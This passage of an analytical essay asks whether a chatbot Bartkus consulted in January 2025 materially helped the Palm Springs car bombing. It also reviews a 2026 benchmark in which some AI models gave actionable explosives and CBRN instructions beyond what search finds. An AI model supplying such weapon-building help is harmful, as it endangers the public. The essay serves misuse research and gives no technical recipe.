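*Palm Springs bombing suspect appears to have posted bomb tests on YouTube* (Looft, Margolin and Kofsky, 2025) describes an archived copy of a channel that investigators believed was Bartkus's, according to a source familiar with the investigation. The videos went back at least six years, to when he was about 19. Several appeared to show tests of homemade explosive devices, and others suggested an interest in radioactive minerals. When asked about the channel, a YouTube spokesperson said the company had terminated "channels associated with the suspect", which supports the attribution but does not fully confirm it.

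Law enforcement sources also told the Los Angeles Times that Bartkus was skilled at assembling explosive devices, and the paper described him as a longtime rocket builder. The sources were anonymous, and people who have just seen the wreckage from a bomb are likely to think its maker was skilled. But the videos existed before the bombing, so hindsight can't account for them.

His filmed tests of small devices do not show that he already knew how to build a car bomb. Looft and colleagues did not date the individual tests, so some may have been recent, and setting off a small device for a camera is much easier than building the car bomb he used in May 2025. If the chatbot helped him, it probably helped him get from small devices to the car bomb.

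The handwritten notes about explosives that agents found at Park's home after the bombing are good evidence that he had some knowledge of his own by May, but they don't reliably show where he got it. The public accounts give no date for the notes, so he could have copied them from a book years earlier or from a chatbot that winter. A chatbot trained on public text could have produced a recipe like the one used in Oklahoma City, so Davis's remark that one of the notes resembled that recipe doesn't settle whether Park used an older source.

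This type of explosive was widely known long before the Palm Springs attack. Antiwar radicals used it at the University of Wisconsin in 1970, killing a researcher, and the Oklahoma City bombing made it notorious in 1995. Journalists, courts and historians have written about these attacks for decades, so an ordinary search could already supply the general idea, though not the practical skill needed to carry out a bombing.

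The table lists the January research with the other known dates. The first row is based on Looft and colleagues, and the other rows are based on the Justice Department and Ding and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By May 2019 | Earliest archived videos attributed to Bartkus |
| October 2022 | Park's first known purchase of ammonium nitrate |
| By mid-2024 | Visits between the two men, according to their relatives |
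| January 2025, exact dates unpublished | Park's first shipments to Bartkus |
| About 22 January 2025 | Bartkus's research in the AI chat application |
| 25 January to 8 February 2025 | Park's stay in Twentynine Palms and the experiments in the garage |
| Days before 17 May 2025 | Park's payment for a further shipment |
| 17 May 2025 | The bombing |

It is not clear whether Park sent the first shipments before or after Bartkus consulted the chatbot. The Justice Department said only that Park sent them "shortly before" he travelled. Davis spoke of six packages, so some may have gone before 22 January and some after. If Park sent them all afterwards, he had about three days before he reached Bartkus's house. That is possible but tight, so at least some of the ammonium nitrate was probably, by a small margin, already on its way when Bartkus consulted the chatbot.

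The earlier purchases are stronger evidence than the order of events in January. Park first bought ammonium nitrate in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a chatbot like today's almost certainly did not give him the idea. By January 2025, Bartkus's friend Park had been acquiring the chemical for more than two years, so Bartkus hardly needed a chatbot to learn about it.

### Whether the advice reached the bomb

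The chatbot contributed technically to the explosion only if it gave Bartkus correct information he did not already have, he acted on it, and the result still affected the device he detonated about 115 days later. Public evidence shows that he asked the chatbot, but not that any of these steps occurred.

During those 115 days, Bartkus and Park spent up to two weeks experimenting, and a person who has tested his own materials will usually trust the results over something he read beforehand. The tests might have exposed any mistakes in the chatbot's advice, or taught Bartkus the same things without it if the advice was right. Either way, the experiments make the final device less dependent on the conversation.

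Park and Bartkus would probably have experimented regardless of the chatbot's answers. Park had probably arranged his trip by 22 January, and the chemicals he sent suggest that the two men already meant to do something with them. If the chatbot influenced the bomb at all, it may well have done so by affecting what they tried in the garage. The timing is consistent with this, since the experiments began within days of the conversation, and in the one published reply the chatbot favoured further testing.

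Bartkus also needed materials, which no chatbot provided. Five days after the attack, the FBI said he had "access to a large quantity of commercially available chemical products" that could make a homemade explosive, but it withheld details of the device, according to the Los Angeles radio station KNX News, *FBI: Palm Springs bombing suspect had access to chemical materials* (2025). In early June, officials were still waiting for an analysis of the chemicals Park had shipped, according to the Los Angeles Times. Investigators still could not conclusively establish that the bomb contained ammonium nitrate, even though a chemical can leave residue at a blast site. Advice leaves no residue, so the best evidence that the chatbot contributed would be a distinctive feature of the bomb that matched one of its answers and that Bartkus was unlikely to have got from anywhere else.

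The chatbot was probably not decisive, because Bartkus had other ways to reach the same result. He had apparently made devices before, his partner had notes of his own, and he had plenty of material and time. The chatbot might still have helped in a smaller way by correcting a mistake, sparing him a failed test or making him more confident that the plan would work.

Hadley thinks critics of the uplift argument overlook contributions of this kind. He writes that they imagine "a single decisive disclosure" that enables someone to build a device they otherwise couldn't. In his view, small amounts of help and encouragement add up over a long exchange, especially for a person who is radicalising alone. This is plausible in general but fits the Palm Springs evidence badly, because the public record describes research on one day and Bartkus had a human companion who shared his beliefs. The argument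 is also very hard to test. If the contributions are too small to identify, nobody can show whether they occurred in any case where an attacker used a chatbot.

### Whether saved time counts

Hadley's definition counts saved time as uplift, which seems right for judging tools. A chatbot that reduces a month's work to a day is more useful to an attacker than one that doesn't, even if every fact it gives is in a library.

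It is less clear that the time saved mattered in this attack. Saving time in January would have changed the outcome only if Bartkus had been short of time, and he waited nearly four months. If his friend's death in April finally moved him to act, as his online posts might suggest, saving a week in January would only have made the wait longer. The saved effort could matter more if it kept him from giving up. But he had apparently been experimenting for years, and he doesn't seem like someone who would abandon a project because he had to read a few more web pages. This is a guess about his character, and a car bomb may have been daunting even to him.

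The AI Incident Database uses the stricter test, which requires an AI system to have played such an important part in the events leading to a harm that the specific harm would not have occurred without it. The editors apply this test with some flexibility. In a note on *Incident 886*, the Las Vegas explosion, they wrote that the case "may raise questions" under the test and that ChatGPT's role appeared to be secondary. They listed it anyway because it was one of the first prominent cases in which press reports linked generative AI to the planning of a violent act.

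In the Palm Springs entry, the editors refer readers to that note and mention the parallels between the two attacks, but they do not say whether Palm Springs meets the standard. The reference suggests that they had similar doubts, although they may only have wanted to point out a related case. The bombing's inclusion in the AI Incident Database therefore shows that the editors thought the reported connection was worth recording. It does not establish that the chatbot caused the bombing, or even that the editors thought it did.

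The editors also dated the two entries differently, using the day Livelsberger consulted ChatGPT for the Las Vegas incident and the day of the bombing for Palm Springs. A researcher who relied only on the database's dates would miss the long gap between the research and the bombing, which is one of the main reasons to doubt that the chatbot was decisive.

### What the 2026 benchmark measured

Tech Against Terrorism announced in a press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (1 July 2026), that it had tested 27 AI models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses. Around a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Hadley, who directs the project, describes the total as nearly 2,500 graded responses, which would mean that each model answered about 90 questions. DW reported slightly different figures of more than 2,300 requests and 32 per cent.

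Hadley writes that the organisation checked whether an answer was more useful than a search by having an automated agent run equivalent web searches for the same prompt. It then compiled what a competent person could have found in public sources "in a comparable period" and graded the difference between that and the model's answer. For the most dangerous kinds of weapon, the evaluation also had to cover the answer's accuracy.

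This benchmark is a better answer to the sceptics than a count of attacks, because it compares chatbots with search. But the result depends heavily on the time limit for searching. A chatbot replies in seconds or minutes, so the benchmark measures speed as well as content. A man with 115 days to look things up, test them and ask a friend could have found out far more than the time-limited search did, which would have removed some of the chatbot's measured advantage.

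The benchmark also graded written answers and did not compare what people could do with and without a chatbot. It therefore cannot show how much an experienced hobbyist would gain from an answer, or whether a beginner could use it.

The headline figure of a third is a poor guide to questions about explosives, which the models refused about 80 per cent of the time. At most about a fifth of the answers to those questions could have given any help. The sample also included two models without working safeguards, which complied with almost everything and raised the average. However, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources in a category covering explosives and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nine gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on.

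Hadley regards all the figures as lower bounds. Each test was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified. Bartkus could ask follow-up questions, and a conversation may have given him more than a single answer would have.

None of this can show what answers Bartkus got from an unnamed product in January 2025. Developers change their models often, and a later model may answer chemistry questions better, refuse more questions, or both, so the 2026 results could overstate or understate the help he received. Some models refused far more than others tested at the same time, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. To measure how much the chatbot added, an expert with the full logs would still need to reconstruct fairly what Bartkus already knew and what he could have found by searching that month.
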